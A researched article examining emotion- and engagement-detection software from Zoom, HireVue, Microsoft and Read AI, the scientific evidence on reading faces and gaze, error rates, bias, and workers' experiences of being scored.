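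The exception for text leaves room for Zoom's own sales tool, now called Zoom Revenue Accelerator. Zoom says the tool analyzes transcripts of meetings and phone calls and reports customers' engagement and sentiment, along with each seller's filler words, talking speed and "patience". Managers can use its dashboards to review their team. According to Zoom, an AI model can also score conversations against a company's own criteria without anyone reviewing each recording. In July, Zoom (2026) announced an update that added prompts for sellers during calls. The announcement does not mention face analysis.

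If Zoom still calculates engagement as it did in 2022, the score comes close to breaking Zoom's own rule, because it counts delays before answering, which are behaviour rather than text. Zoom could defensibly reply that engagement isn't an emotion, but the customer on the other end of the call may not care much about the distinction.

Administrators can disable sentiment analysis in a separate Zoom product for reviewing customer-service calls. Zoom's *Insights* says that this hides the scores, whereas Read AI says that it stops calculating its own.

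Zoom's rule also applies to Zoom's AI features, but other companies sell their own. In early 2025, Zoom's app marketplace listed Uniphore's *Q for Sales*, which gives sellers live help based on customers' sentiment and engagement. Raconteur had reported in 2022 that the product analyzed facial expressions, tone of voice and gestures. MorphCast, whose software analyzes meeting participants' emotions, markets itself as a replacement for Zoom's old attention tracker, which checked which window was open. In *Zoom Attention Tracking* (Damiani), the company says that the tracker's removal in 2020 "left a void" for hosts and that its product fills it while respecting privacy.

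### HireVue: facial analysis in job interviews

HireVue's customers ask applicants to answer set questions on video, usually as a first screening for jobs with many applicants. The software transcribes and assesses the answers and sorts applicants into tiers by predicted success in the role. Until 2020, it also assessed facial muscle movements, such as a smile or a furrowed brow.

On 6 November 2019, EPIC asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, to investigate HireVue, alleging that the company's practices were unfair and deceptive. According to Bloomberg Law, EPIC argued that the algorithms were secret, in some cases even from HireVue, so applicants could not know how the company was using their data or meaningfully consent. This privacy objection would stand even if the predictions were excellent. By its own later account, EPIC had also called the tools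 unproven and prone to bias (EPIC, 2021).

EPIC (2019) also charged that HireVue "falsely denies it uses facial recognition". HireVue's denial, like David Shim's about Read AI, could have been true in the narrow sense, but it could still have led an applicant to think that nobody was analyzing their face.

HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis. SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* reports that the company had stopped in March 2020, four months after the complaint. HireVue said its internal research had shown that language analysis had improved so much that visual analysis "no longer significantly added value". Lindsey Zuloaga, its chief data scientist, said that what people say and what their faces do often align closely. Zuloaga added that facial movements did correlate with performance in some customer-facing jobs, but that most of the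 time the information wasn't necessary.

This is a narrower admission than it may sound. A signal can predict something by itself and still add nothing to a better signal that overlaps with it. With two predictors, the share of the variation in job performance that they explain together is

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2*r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are each predictor's correlation with performance and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Take some invented figures. If the score for a candidate's words correlates with performance at 0.40, it explains 16% of the variation. If the score for the face correlates at 0.25, it explains about 6% by itself. If the two scores correlate with each other at 0.60, then together they explain (0.16 + 0.0625 − 0.12) / 0.64, or 16.02%. Filming the face has added two hundredths of a percentage point.

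HireVue was in effect conceding that facial analysis had become redundant, but not that it had always been meaningless. Merve Hickok, an AI ethics lecturer whom SHRM interviewed, went further and said that facial analysis had never been independently and scientifically validated as a predictor of job success.

Redundancy is still a strong argument for privacy. An employer might defend an intrusive measurement by saying it leads to better hiring, but that defence fails if using the transcript alone works just as well.

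Reputation also mattered. Kevin Parker, HireVue's chief executive, said that the visual components had come to contribute so little that they weren't "worth the concern" they caused. It is hard to say whether the small benefit or the public anger influenced the company more. HireVue waited ten months to announce the change, and a company that only wanted to calm its critics would presumably have told them sooner. With the announcement, it released an outside audit, which found that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. The audit covered only one representative use, ready-made assessments for early-career candidates.

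HireVue kept analyzing speech after it stopped analyzing faces. EPIC complained that the company would still use intonation and behaviour, with similar risks to privacy and fairness, and Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) made the same point. Zuloaga told SHRM that pauses and tone were small factors and were under review for bias, while Parker stressed that the software mainly assessed the content of answers. Shaak's *Video Screening Co. HireVue Illegally Collected Illinois Job Applicants' Facial Scans* reports that a year after the announcement, an applicant filed a proposed class action in Illinois alleging that the company had collected facial data without informed consent.

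### Microsoft: emotion inference for developers

Other companies build Microsoft's Face service into their products. A developer sends it a picture, and it returns information about any face it finds. In June 2022, Microsoft announced that the service would no longer infer emotional states or report gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair or makeup. These features became unavailable to new customers on 21 June 2022, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them.

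Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* gives three reasons specific to emotion: privacy, the lack of consensus on what "emotions" are, and the inability to generalize the link between expression and feeling "across use cases, regions, and demographics". It adds that customers could misuse predictions of the wider group of attributes to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. Microsoft had consulted researchers inside and outside the company. Reuters reported in *Microsoft stops selling emotion-reading tech, limits face recognition* that the company had been reviewing since at least the year before whether emotion recognition was rooted in science.

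Microsoft, which had been selling the technology, gave much franker reasons than HireVue did. Its reasons overlap with the first two objections in the letter Zoom had received six weeks earlier.

Microsoft still gives developers head pose and facial landmarks without an application. The Vonage tutorial computes its attention score from head pose alone, and a developer could probably rebuild a basic smile detector from the landmarks around the mouth. Microsoft also still offers facial recognition to customers whose intended use it approves, but customers cannot apply to use emotion estimation.

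The other exception is for accessibility. Microsoft said it would keep using the withdrawn capabilities in products such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind people. If software can't reliably infer feelings from expressions across different groups of people, it can't do so for a blind user either, and the person being described may not have agreed to it. But a blind user who hears that a friend is smiling learns roughly what a sighted person would see and can ask the friend about it, and no employer receives a score. Microsoft evidently thought that the use mattered as well as the accuracy, which is close to the privacy campaigners' argument.

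Emotional AI's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* points out that the retirement applied only to the Azure Face services. It argues that Microsoft's promise to carefully analyze all systems that claim to infer emotions was a much weaker commitment.

### Privacy, validity or reputation

One way to distinguish the companies' motives is to ask what would justify restoring each feature. The answer is clearest for Zoom's attention tracker. Zoom removed it permanently as part of a privacy apology, and a version that could tell a meeting document from a shopping site would have had to monitor people more closely. Zoom conceded on privacy, though concern for its reputation explains the timing, since the feature had existed before people outside the business world paid much attention.

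HireVue's stated reason for dropping facial analysis would allow the company to bring it back. If a future model could detect something in faces that transcripts missed, the analysis would no longer be redundant, and fear of public anger would be the only remaining reason not to use it. Almost nothing HireVue said in 2021 amounts to accepting EPIC's view that secretly scoring a face is wrong in itself.

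Microsoft falls between Zoom and HireVue. Better science might settle the definition of emotion and the differences between populations, but it would not remove Microsoft's stated concerns about privacy and misuse. Microsoft conceded more in principle than the other two companies, but only for one service.

None of these companies seems to have lost much by withdrawing its feature. Zoom dropped an optional indicator while its user numbers were growing rapidly, HireVue dropped a component that by its own account added little, and Microsoft dropped a few outputs of one of its many services. The withdrawals are therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if reading faces made it a lot of money. Read AI may find it harder to give up, because it uses listeners' reactions to decide what to emphasize in the notes that people pay for.

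## Whether faces and gaze show attention or rapport

Microsoft stopped selling emotion inference in 2022, partly on the grounds that the link between expression and feeling doesn't generalize across regions and groups of people. Engagement scores rely on that link. Attention scores also depend on attentive people looking at the screen, and rapport scores on people who get on well showing it in their faces. Researchers have tested all three assumptions, and the evidence is more mixed than either vendors or campaigners suggest.

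### Scowls, smiles and feelings

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019) reviewed research on facial expressions of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Each emotion has a textbook face, such as a scowl for anger or a wide-eyed gasp for fear. In a typical experiment, researchers show people something likely to provoke one of the emotions, ask them how they feel and record how their faces move. The largest pooled analysis in the review covered 76 studies and 4,487 people. On average, people made the textbook face in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion.

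Lisa Feldman Barrett, the review's lead author, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report* that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling*, from her university, Northeastern, gives 30%. By either figure, software that looks for a scowl would miss at least seven angry people in ten. It would also flag people who aren't angry, because people scowl when they concentrate. This second error may be worse in a meeting, where a listener who frowns at a difficult slide could lose points for mood because they are following it.

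Nobody knows how common such false alarms are. Barrett and colleagues found that most studies don't report how often a facial movement appears without the emotion it supposedly signals. They also describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other gave a Duchenne smile, which lifts the cheeks as well as the lips and is often considered sincere. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighter's reported happiness did. Software that relies on smiles may therefore misclassify someone as unhappy when they are listening happily on mute, with nobody to smile at.

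Training software on performed emotions doesn't solve the problem. People who pose an emotion produce the textbook face much more reliably than people who feel it, so posed pictures mostly show what people believe emotions look like. Even professional actors' expressions vary when they have a detailed situation to act. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors portrayed 13 categories of emotion, and only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific facial expressions.

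### The case for reading expressions

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled the experiments again and found that emotions and their predicted expressions had an average co-occurrence of just 0.13 when they counted only complete textbook expressions. A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), disputes this interpretation. It argues that the same analyses reveal an association up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the pooled effects in social and personality psychology.

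Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. Barrett and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.31 between the intensity of an expression and a measure of the emotion. That is a respectable result for a theory of emotion, but it is little help in judging one person. Suppose that scowling and anger both follow a bell curve, and that you guess that anyone who scowls more than the median person is also angrier than the median person. With a correlation of *r*, the share of correct guesses is

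1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π = 0.5 + 0.315/3.142 ≈ 0.60

An effect that social psychologists consider impressive raises the accuracy of a manager's guess about a particular employee from 50%, the rate expected from a coin toss, to 60%.

The defenders' better argument is that six textbook expressions are too crude a test. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analyzed 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. A model that learns such patterns from data could detect information that a checklist of scowls and smiles misses. Barrett and colleagues argue that a face's meaning depends on the situation, the person and the culture, and software that also has the transcript and the voice has some of that context. Their review is strong evidence against inferring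 mood from a frown alone, but weaker evidence against a system that combines signals.

The whole dispute is also a step removed from engagement, since none of the six emotions is attention, interest or boredom.

### Looking away to think

Gaze seems a more direct sign of attention than a smile, but people often look away to think. Glenberg, Schroeder and Robertson (1998) found that people looked away more often when questions were harder. Looking away also improved their performance, presumably by shutting out distractions. Doherty-Sneddon and Phelps (2005) questioned eight-year-olds face to face and over live video. In both settings, the children looked away more when the questions were harder.

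A colleague who stares at the ceiling while working out a budget figure may be the most attentive person on the call. Under the Vonage rule, they would get no credit for attention once their head tilted back by 30°. Under Read AI's rule, they might not lose credit if they kept their head still.

It is at least as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that someone who is looking is paying attention. Reichle, Reineberg and Schooler (2010) tracked the eyes of four people as they read the whole of *Sense and Sensibility* on a screen. The readers' eyes kept moving across the text after their minds had wandered, but rested longer on each spot, and the length or rarity of a word had less effect on how long they looked at it.

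Eye movements can in principle reveal a wandering mind, but the evidence comes from how readers' eyes respond to particular words. A webcam tracker that is off by 4 cm can't determine which word someone is reading. It can only show that the person is facing the screen, as the daydreaming readers were too.

Gaze can still be informative. Someone who has turned away from the screen for forty minutes probably isn't studying the slides. But a score based on gaze systematically underrates people who look away to think and overrates people who daydream while looking at the screen.

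### Rapport in groups of strangers

In *Detecting Low Rapport During Natural Interactions in Small Groups from Non-Verbal Behaviour*, Müller, Huang and Bulling (2018) tried to identify group members whom the others hadn't warmed to. They recruited 78 German speakers on a university campus and formed 22 groups of three or four strangers. Each group discussed a controversial topic for about 20 minutes. The researchers let participants believe that the cameras would start only after this discussion, so that they would behave naturally. Afterwards, the researchers told them the truth and asked for consent to use the recordings.

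The labels came from the participants, who each rated every other member of their group on 18 questions. The researchers averaged the ratings each person received and counted the lowest quarter, 19 people, as having low rapport. These ratings are a better source than onlookers' impressions. Müller and colleagues cite earlier work in which outside observers had trouble matching the ratings of people in the conversation. Read AI and Vedernikov's team both trained their software on observers' impressions.

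The researchers also tested the model only on people who were not in its training data. They trained it on all the groups but one, tested it on the remaining group, and repeated this for each group in turn. The model ranked people by how likely they were to have low rapport. The ranking was scored by average precision, which is higher when the people who did have low rapport are nearer the top of the list. A random ranking would get 0.25 here, and a perfect one would get 1. Facial features alone got 0.70, tone of voice got 0.30, and a personality questionnaire, with no footage, got 0.43.

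The face did carry information about rapport, but some of the signals were surprising. Low rapport was associated with a wrinkled nose, tightened lips and parted lips. Parted lips mostly meant that the person was talking, and people who talked a lot tended to get worse ratings. Theorists treat mirroring as a sign of coordination, but leaving out the measures of it raised the score slightly, to 0.72.

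In these groups, people who spent more time face to face with others tended to have lower rapport, although Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal had listed gaze towards the other person as a sign of rapport. Müller and colleagues think the most likely reason is that everyone turns to whoever is speaking, and the people who talked most got poor ratings. A product that scored rapport by eye contact would have given those people high scores.

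A meeting product couldn't adopt this model as it is. The study had only 19 low-rapport cases, all among strangers, and used cameras placed to catch each face from several angles. "Low" also meant only the bottom quarter of ratings. The average rating was 5.4 out of 7 and most people fell between 5 and 6, so many in the bottom quarter had made a decent impression, and it would be harsh to tell them they had failed to build rapport.

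### A 94% score from heart rate

Vedernikov and colleagues' 2024 result looks much stronger. Their model reached 94% accuracy from heart rate alone, and 96% with head position and facial movements added. They trained it on psychology students' ratings of social-services employees in real work meetings, and in control sessions those ratings correlated with one another at over 0.8. But they tested the model on employees who also appeared in its training footage.

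That last detail may explain much of the score. Each label covered a five-second stretch of video, while the heart-rate data came from a longer window centred on that stretch. If the window lasts *w* seconds, adjacent stretches share (*w* − 5)/*w* of their heart-rate data.

| Heart-rate window | Data shared by adjacent stretches | Accuracy from heart rate alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 50% | 49.4% |
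| 60 seconds | 92% | 81.6% |
| 120 seconds | 96% | 91.1% |
| 240 seconds | 98% | 94.0% |

Vedernikov and colleagues attribute the rise to better measurement, since heart-rate variability takes minutes to measure, and that is surely part of the reason. But their best models used a nearest-neighbour method, which labels a new stretch by finding the most similar ones in the training data. If the test and training stretches came from the same recordings, the most similar one would often be the stretch just before or after. It would share 98% of the heart-rate data and, because engagement changes slowly, would usually have the same label. The model could then score well by matching adjacent stretches, without having learned much about engagement.

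Testing the model on people who were not in its training data would settle the question, but the team reported no such test. On DAiSEE, a public collection of ten-second webcam clips of online students, their heart-rate method scored 54%, while the best rival system they listed scored 67%. The clips were too short to test longer windows.

The extra two points from behaviour are also less impressive than they look because the students' instructions partly defined low engagement as looking away and high engagement as speaking or nodding. Head position and facial movements were therefore bound to help predict the label, whether or not they reveal what a person is taking in.

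### What the best systems manage in 2026

More recent results come from MultiMediate, a yearly contest in which teams estimate from moment to moment how engaged people in recorded conversations appear. Funk, Withanage Don and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Estimation in Human-Robot and Human-Human Interactions across Domain, Age and Culture*, describe the latest round, in which 13 teams took part. Two-thirds of a team's overall score comes from recordings of adult conversations, and the rest from children's play sessions. For the conversations, the contest uses the concordance correlation coefficient, which compares the software's predictions *x* with human ratings *y*:

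CCC = 2*r*σₓσᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²)

Here *r* is the ordinary correlation, each σ is a standard deviation and each μ is an average. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The measure is stricter than correlation, since predictions that followed every rise and fall in the ratings but were always one standard deviation too high would score only 2/(1 + 1 + 1), or 0.67. A score of 0.82 therefore doesn't mean the software is right 82% of the time.

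The organizers also trained a simple model on one kind of signal at a time. For faces, they used OpenFace, the program that Müller and Vedernikov used for their measurements.

| Recordings | Simple model, face and gaze | Simple model, voice | Best 2026 entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs speaking English, French or German | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Pairs speaking Arabic, Indonesian, Italian or Spanish | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
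| Pairs speaking Japanese or Chinese | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| German discussion groups | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

The best entries follow human ratings closely, even in four languages for which the contest supplied no training recordings. The middle columns matter more for the privacy argument. With the simple model, a webcam tool's measurements of the face and eyes were nearly useless for predicting the ratings, while pitch, loudness and other qualities of the voice did far better. A more sophisticated model would get more out of the face, but a company that films people to measure their engagement should have to show how much video improves on audio alone.

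Visual methods also worked poorly in new settings. One large video network scored 0.61 on the European pairs but 0.02 on the German groups, who sat around a table. The score for voice measurements fell only from 0.55 to 0.45. A meeting assistant must handle similar changes, from a one-to-one call to a conference room with six people at one end of a table. Adapting a model to the new setting helps a great deal (0.75 in the last row), but it requires labelled recordings of that setting.

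General-purpose AI models have so far helped less than one might expect. *Semantic-Enhanced Sparse Temporal Modeling for Dynamic Engagement Estimation in Multimodal Interactions* (Yu, Ghazali and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry, which ran the video, sound and dialogue of each stretch through Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and fed the output into the team's own system. On the validation recordings of European pairs, that system scored 0.85 without the Gemini output and 0.86 with it, while the Gemini output alone scored 0.65. Funk and colleagues write that progress on the older tasks seems to be levelling off, with the best score on those pairs up by only 0.03 in a year.

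Models without any special training did much worse on single faces. Goyal, Shah and Rao (2026), in *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition*, showed five models one still frame from each of 300 DAiSEE clips and asked for an engagement rating from 0 to 3. No model scored above about 0.10 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking one model to describe the student before giving a rating raised its accuracy from 5% to 39% on the same pictures. GPT-4o refused 98% of such requests because they involved describing a real person's face.

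The models were old by mid-2026, and a still frame leaves out movement, so newer video models could well do better. In *Context Matters* (2026), a video model without special training identified what students were doing in 52.1% of 46 classroom clips and had trouble telling reading from writing.

Goyal and colleagues got a much better result, a kappa of about 0.60, when they asked for one rating of a whole classroom. This task was easier, which partly explains the improvement. The labels came from visible acts, so a raised hand counted as high engagement and phone use as none. They also recommend this approach for privacy, because the rating describes the room and not a named student. When they examined how one of the models, CLIP, represented the single faces, they found that it grouped pictures by the student's identity, which an engagement tool doesn't need, rather than by how engaged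 the student looked.

### Why 80% accuracy can mean half the flags are wrong

Even a good detector can wrongly flag many attentive people. Suppose that 100 people attend a meeting, 20 of them aren't paying attention, and the detector is right 80% of the time for both groups. It correctly flags 16 of the 20 inattentive people. It also wrongly flags 20% of the 80 attentive people, which is another 16, so half of the 32 people it flags were paying attention.

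In general, if a share *p* of the audience is inattentive and the detector is right for a share *a* of each group, the proportion of flags that are correct is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*))

The answer depends heavily on *p*. If only 5 of the 100 people are inattentive, the same detector flags 4 of them and 19 others, so 83% of its flags are wrong. If 40 are inattentive, the highest figure Read AI gives for disengagement, it flags 32 correctly and 12 wrongly. Its flags are therefore least reliable in the most attentive teams.

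The same detector can be quite accurate about the audience as a whole. If it flags 32% of people, and its developer knows that it is right 80% of the time for each group, simple algebra recovers the true share of inattentive people:

*p* = (0.32 − 0.20) / (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.20

A presenter can learn that about a fifth of the room has stopped paying attention, even if nobody can confidently identify those people. This works only if the error rates hold for that audience, but it is a good reason to show presenters a single figure for the room.

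### Whose faces the software gets wrong

The example spreads the mistakes evenly over the attentive people, but real mistakes cluster. Suppose that 10 of the 80 attentive listeners habitually look away while they listen, and the detector wrongly flags 8 of those 10 but only 8 of the other 70. Its overall accuracy is still 80%, but those who look away have an 80% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with about 11% for the other attentive listeners. Averaging over more meetings makes this worse, because random errors cancel out and the errors caused by habit remain.

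Engagement tracking is likely to misjudge autistic people, among others. Many find eye contact uncomfortable or distracting and listen better without it. Trevisan, Hoskyn and Birmingham (2018) pooled 39 studies and found that autistic participants made facial expressions less often and for less time than others, and were less likely to mirror other people's, but their expressions were no less intense. A tool that counts nods and smiles would score this difference in style as a lack of interest.

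Sarver and colleagues (2015) gave memory tasks to boys with and without ADHD. The boys with ADHD did better when they moved more, while the other boys did worse. If the same holds for adults in meetings, a rule that treats head movement as a sign of distraction will mark some people with ADHD as distracted when they are paying closer attention.

Eye conditions cause more mechanical errors. In strabismus, the two eyes point in different directions, so the software gets two conflicting gaze angles. Nystagmus makes the eyes move constantly, and some people with it turn their head to one side to see more steadily. That turn would lower their score under any rule based on head angle.

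The evidence on culture is more substantial, but it mostly concerns emotions. In *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople*, participants could copy photographs of all the textbook faces, but when they responded to emotional scenarios, they clearly produced the expected face only for happiness and surprise. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports little sign that people in a Tanzanian foraging community interpret faces as Western theories predict. On engagement, the best MultiMediate score was lower for Japanese and Chinese speakers than for Europeans, although the contest provided training recordings in both languages. Yu and colleagues note that the human ratings of the Japanese and Chinese recordings stayed level for long stretches and then jumped suddenly, so some of the gap may come from the raters.

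Skin tone affects several of these measurements. In tests by Akgül's team, gaze models made larger errors on faces labelled Afro-American than on faces labelled Caucasian. Rhue (2018) ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial emotion services. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players who smiled as much, and Microsoft's service, since withdrawn, rated them as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous. Heart rate is harder to measure by camera on dark skin because melanin absorbs more of the light. Nowara, McDuff and Veeraraghavan (2020) pooled tests of this method and found that accuracy dropped significantly for people with the darkest skin.

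Developers can reduce some of these errors with broader training data, as they have in other areas of face analysis. Differences between individuals are harder to deal with. A system could compare each person with their own normal behaviour, but that requires a lasting record of how they usually look and move. Otherwise, an employee who wants to contest a low score may have to tell a manager about a diagnosis they had kept private. Gaze records can also reveal sensitive facts directly.

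### Unfair if wrong, intrusive if right

Privacy advocates can use this evidence to argue that the score does harm whether or not it is accurate. An inaccurate score is unfair to the people it misjudges, while an accurate one exposes something that people could previously keep to themselves. Improving the detector reduces the first harm but increases the second. In the meeting of 100 people, a detector that is right 80% of the time wrongly flags 16 attentive people and exposes 16 of the 20 inattentive ones. At 95% accuracy those numbers are 4 and 19, and at 100% they are 0 and 20.

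Whether the perfect detector is objectionable depends on whether those 20 people have been wronged. An employer could reply that it pays for their attention, and that a supervisor in the same room would have noticed them yawning. That reply has some force when people are simply inattentive, but less when their inattention comes from grief, illness or a new medication, since an accurate score would reflect that too. The score also stays in a report that other people can open, unlike a supervisor's passing glance. The attentive majority would benefit from accuracy, and some of them might welcome a tool that finally counted their note-taking as work.

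The dilemma is weaker for tools that don't judge named people. A figure for the whole room can be useful at 80% accuracy and, if the room is large enough, doesn't expose any individual. A score that only the person being scored can see is less dangerous, whether it is right or wrong. Both halves of the dilemma apply to individual scores that reach a manager, and the first is more pressing at present. The strongest results come from research systems that also use the voice and the other speaker's behaviour, and these systems reproduce a rater's impression of how engaged someone looked.

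## What workers say about being read by a camera

Workers whose employers use emotion recognition complain about wrong readings, but they complain more about employers trying to read their emotions at all. For *Emotion AI at Work* (2023), Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed 15 US workers for about 90 minutes each between June and October 2021. Six said their employer already used software to infer their feelings: three customer-service representatives, a teacher, a healthcare aide and a research associate. The other nine knew only that their employer monitored them in some way. The interviewers asked these nine to imagine that existing tools, such as security cameras, could also detect emotion.

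"Emotion AI" is the researchers' term for software that infers feelings from faces, voices, messages or wearable sensors. At least four of the six workers who had experienced it described the use of video. The researchers avoided words such as "surveillance" unless the worker used them first, and saved questions about privacy until the end, so they probably didn't prompt the complaints. But they relied on the workers' own descriptions of what the software did, and 15 people can't represent a national workforce. Most of the six also had jobs that already involved being friendly.

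### Emotional labour and emotional privacy

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild coined the term "emotional labour" for inducing or suppressing feelings to show the emotion a job requires. An example is a call-centre agent staying cheerful with an abusive customer. Employers have always expected this, but a supervisor can listen to only a few calls, whereas software can check them all. One customer-service representative told Roemmich and colleagues that when the software rated her as not perky enough, it sent a prompt: "Hey, we need you to smile more, you got this!" She is a Black woman, and some customers refused her help once they realized that. Everyone had to stay upbeat, but that was harder for her than for colleagues whom customers treated decently.

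Emotional privacy is the researchers' term for privacy over one's emotions. The workers accepted that an employer could care about a professional manner, but they objected to software that used their manner to work out their feelings. A social worker said she would answer a staff survey about her feelings, because she could decide what to put in it. A teacher didn't want software to reveal even that she was happy in her job. "You don't pay me to have conversations about how I'm feeling," she said.

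Workers also use emotional labour to protect their emotional privacy. Another teacher, whose school district analyzed her face and voice during remote lessons, disagreed with an automated lesson plan and didn't want her employer to know. She controlled her expression and lowered her voice so that the software wouldn't detect her disagreement. Roemmich and colleagues argue that emotion AI defeats this protection because it infers what the worker is trying to hide.

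That argument depends on an ability the software mostly lacks. The better systems reproduce an observer's impression of a face, so a teacher who looks calm will probably get a calm reading. Her feelings stay private, but she has to keep looking calm for as long as the camera is on. Roemmich and colleagues reply that the harm doesn't depend on accuracy, because people who believe software can read them will change their behaviour anyway. The same teacher said she felt unable even to have negative feelings at work, since she expected an investigation if she got "a little heated" one day. The reply is convincing as an argument about strain but weaker as one about privacy, because an employer fooled by a calm face hasn't learned what the teacher feels.

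### Jobs threatened and lost

Some of the workers described consequences for people's jobs:

- The teacher with the automated lesson plan said her employer used the readings to coach staff on how to express themselves, and warned that those who fell short "might not get rehired".
- A call-centre worker said a colleague's performance review combined video-based emotion tracking with other data and concluded that the colleague was dissatisfied. Managers then questioned whether the colleague was "up to the role".
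- The same worker said that everyone had to sign a consent form for the camera tracking to keep their job, and that one person who wouldn't sign it willingly had to leave. Pressure of this kind is why European law gives employees' consent little weight.
- The healthcare aide described a colleague in early pregnancy whose employer raised concerns about her negative emotions and her lack of warmth towards patients. The colleague felt forced to reveal the pregnancy to explain herself. The employer later told her to improve or quit, and she left.

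Of everything in the interviews, these four accounts come closest to documenting that a worker was disciplined over a score. They are detailed, and the pregnancy case shows how an accurate reading can be as damaging as a false one. But the employers are unnamed, their side is missing, and three of the four accounts are about someone other than the worker interviewed. The emotion data was only one part of the performance review, so the colleague might have faced the same doubts without it. None of the four accounts mentions a gaze score.

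One interviewee, an audit manager, recalled having to dismiss a woman without cause and thought that emotion readings would have supplied "concrete data" with which to "build a case". She also thought the software would be useful for detecting extreme emotions, particularly in women. As far as she knew, her employer had no such system, so her example is hypothetical. Still, it suggests that managers could be tempted to use a score as a pretext, as some employees fear.

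### What 395 people hoped for and feared

A larger study, *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, 2023), analyzed written answers from 395 US adults about what they would expect from emotion recognition at work. About three-quarters of the participants came from a sample balanced by age, sex and ethnicity, and the rest from an extra sample of people of colour, transgender and non-binary people, and people with experience of mental illness.

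Participants first rated 28 short scenarios. In half, the employer's software detected emotions from images or video of the face, and in the rest, from speech or writing. Each scenario gave a reason that could sound helpful, such as diagnosing mental illness early. Participants then described in their own words any benefits and risks they saw for themselves. About 32% named no benefit. The table gives the share of all participants who raised each point.

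| Hoped-for benefit | Share | Feared harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support from an employer who notices a problem | 30.6% | Loss of privacy | 50.9% |
| Early detection of illness | 15.9% | Unfair decisions about firing, promotion or benefits | 33.4% |
| Better management of workload and performance | 15.4% | Prying into things irrelevant to the job | 20% |
| A safer workplace | 10.9% | More power for employers | 19.7% |
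| Less stigma about mental health | 5% | Worse performance under scrutiny | 8.1% |
| Less biased decisions | 3% | Wrong conclusions about health | 5% |

People volunteered these points, so the percentages reflect what came to mind, not how many would agree if asked. Someone who didn't mention safety may still value it. Privacy came out well ahead even though the scenarios probably inflated the left side of the table by suggesting many of those benefits and none of the harms.

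The hopes deserve to be taken seriously, because some came from people with a lot to gain. One participant with a mental health condition wanted a system that could spot a relapse of obsessive-compulsive disorder before they noticed it themselves. Another hoped that software would alert his employer when he was burnt out. A transgender woman looking for work thought it might judge her more objectively than an employer would. In the interviews by Roemmich and colleagues, a production supervisor who worked around dangerous machinery saw value in detecting fatigue, but she worried about her own face, which people tend to read as stern or upset when she is happy.

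Most of these benefits depend on what the employer does next. An alert about burnout helps if it leads to a lighter workload, but the same alert could persuade a manager to promote somebody else. The person watching for a relapse doesn't need the employer to see anything. Much of the benefit for wellbeing could come from a private tool, and the risk comes mainly from sharing the result with the employer. Safety is different because colleagues have an interest in knowing if the person operating a press is falling asleep.

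The harms and benefits in the table are all predictions. Corvite and colleagues didn't select participants for having used the technology. One participant feared that being analyzed "would ironically have a negative effect on my mental health". This is plausible, but the study didn't measure anyone's mental health before and after such analysis.

### Workers shown their own readings

People may react differently when they see how the software labelled their expressions. For *I Didn't Know I Looked Angry* (2022), Kaur, McDuff and colleagues put webcams on the monitors of 15 employees of a large technology company for one working day. Software labelled each expression as neutral or as one of seven emotions, and logged the employees' typing, mouse use and open windows. The employees also noted how they felt in a diary about every half hour. The next day, each of them went through the results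 with a researcher.

The researchers had both a software reading and a diary entry for 215 moments. They sorted each into positive, neutral or negative, and the two agreed 35.4% of the time. The diary entries were spread fairly evenly over the three categories, so random guessing would have matched them about a third of the time. The software's most common label for every participant was neutral, since people rarely show much expression while working at a computer. Its other labels were often wrong. It labeled a yawn as surprise, and a short participant who sat far back and looked up at the screen as angry. Another participant, who fidgeted and glanced at passers-by, suspected that it had labeled the sideways looks as contempt.

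Kaur and colleagues raised the agreement to 58.6% by looking for spikes in each emotion, ignoring whatever a person's face showed nearly all day, and adding the activity logs. If someone was typing busily and leaning in, the researchers treated a negative or neutral face as positive, because participants had said they felt good when absorbed in a task. They devised this correction using the same 15 people, so it could work less well on others. It also reduced privacy, because the software had to record more of what the person was doing to interpret the face better.

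Yet the participants judged 85% of the readings accurate when they saw them charted alongside their diary notes. This was a slightly different test, of whether the software had described their facial movements and activity well, and most had begun with very low expectations of it. Still, a chart can feel right to the person it describes even when the feelings it implies don't match what they wrote the day before. This is a reason for caution about Read AI's early users, who told the company that its scores were accurate.

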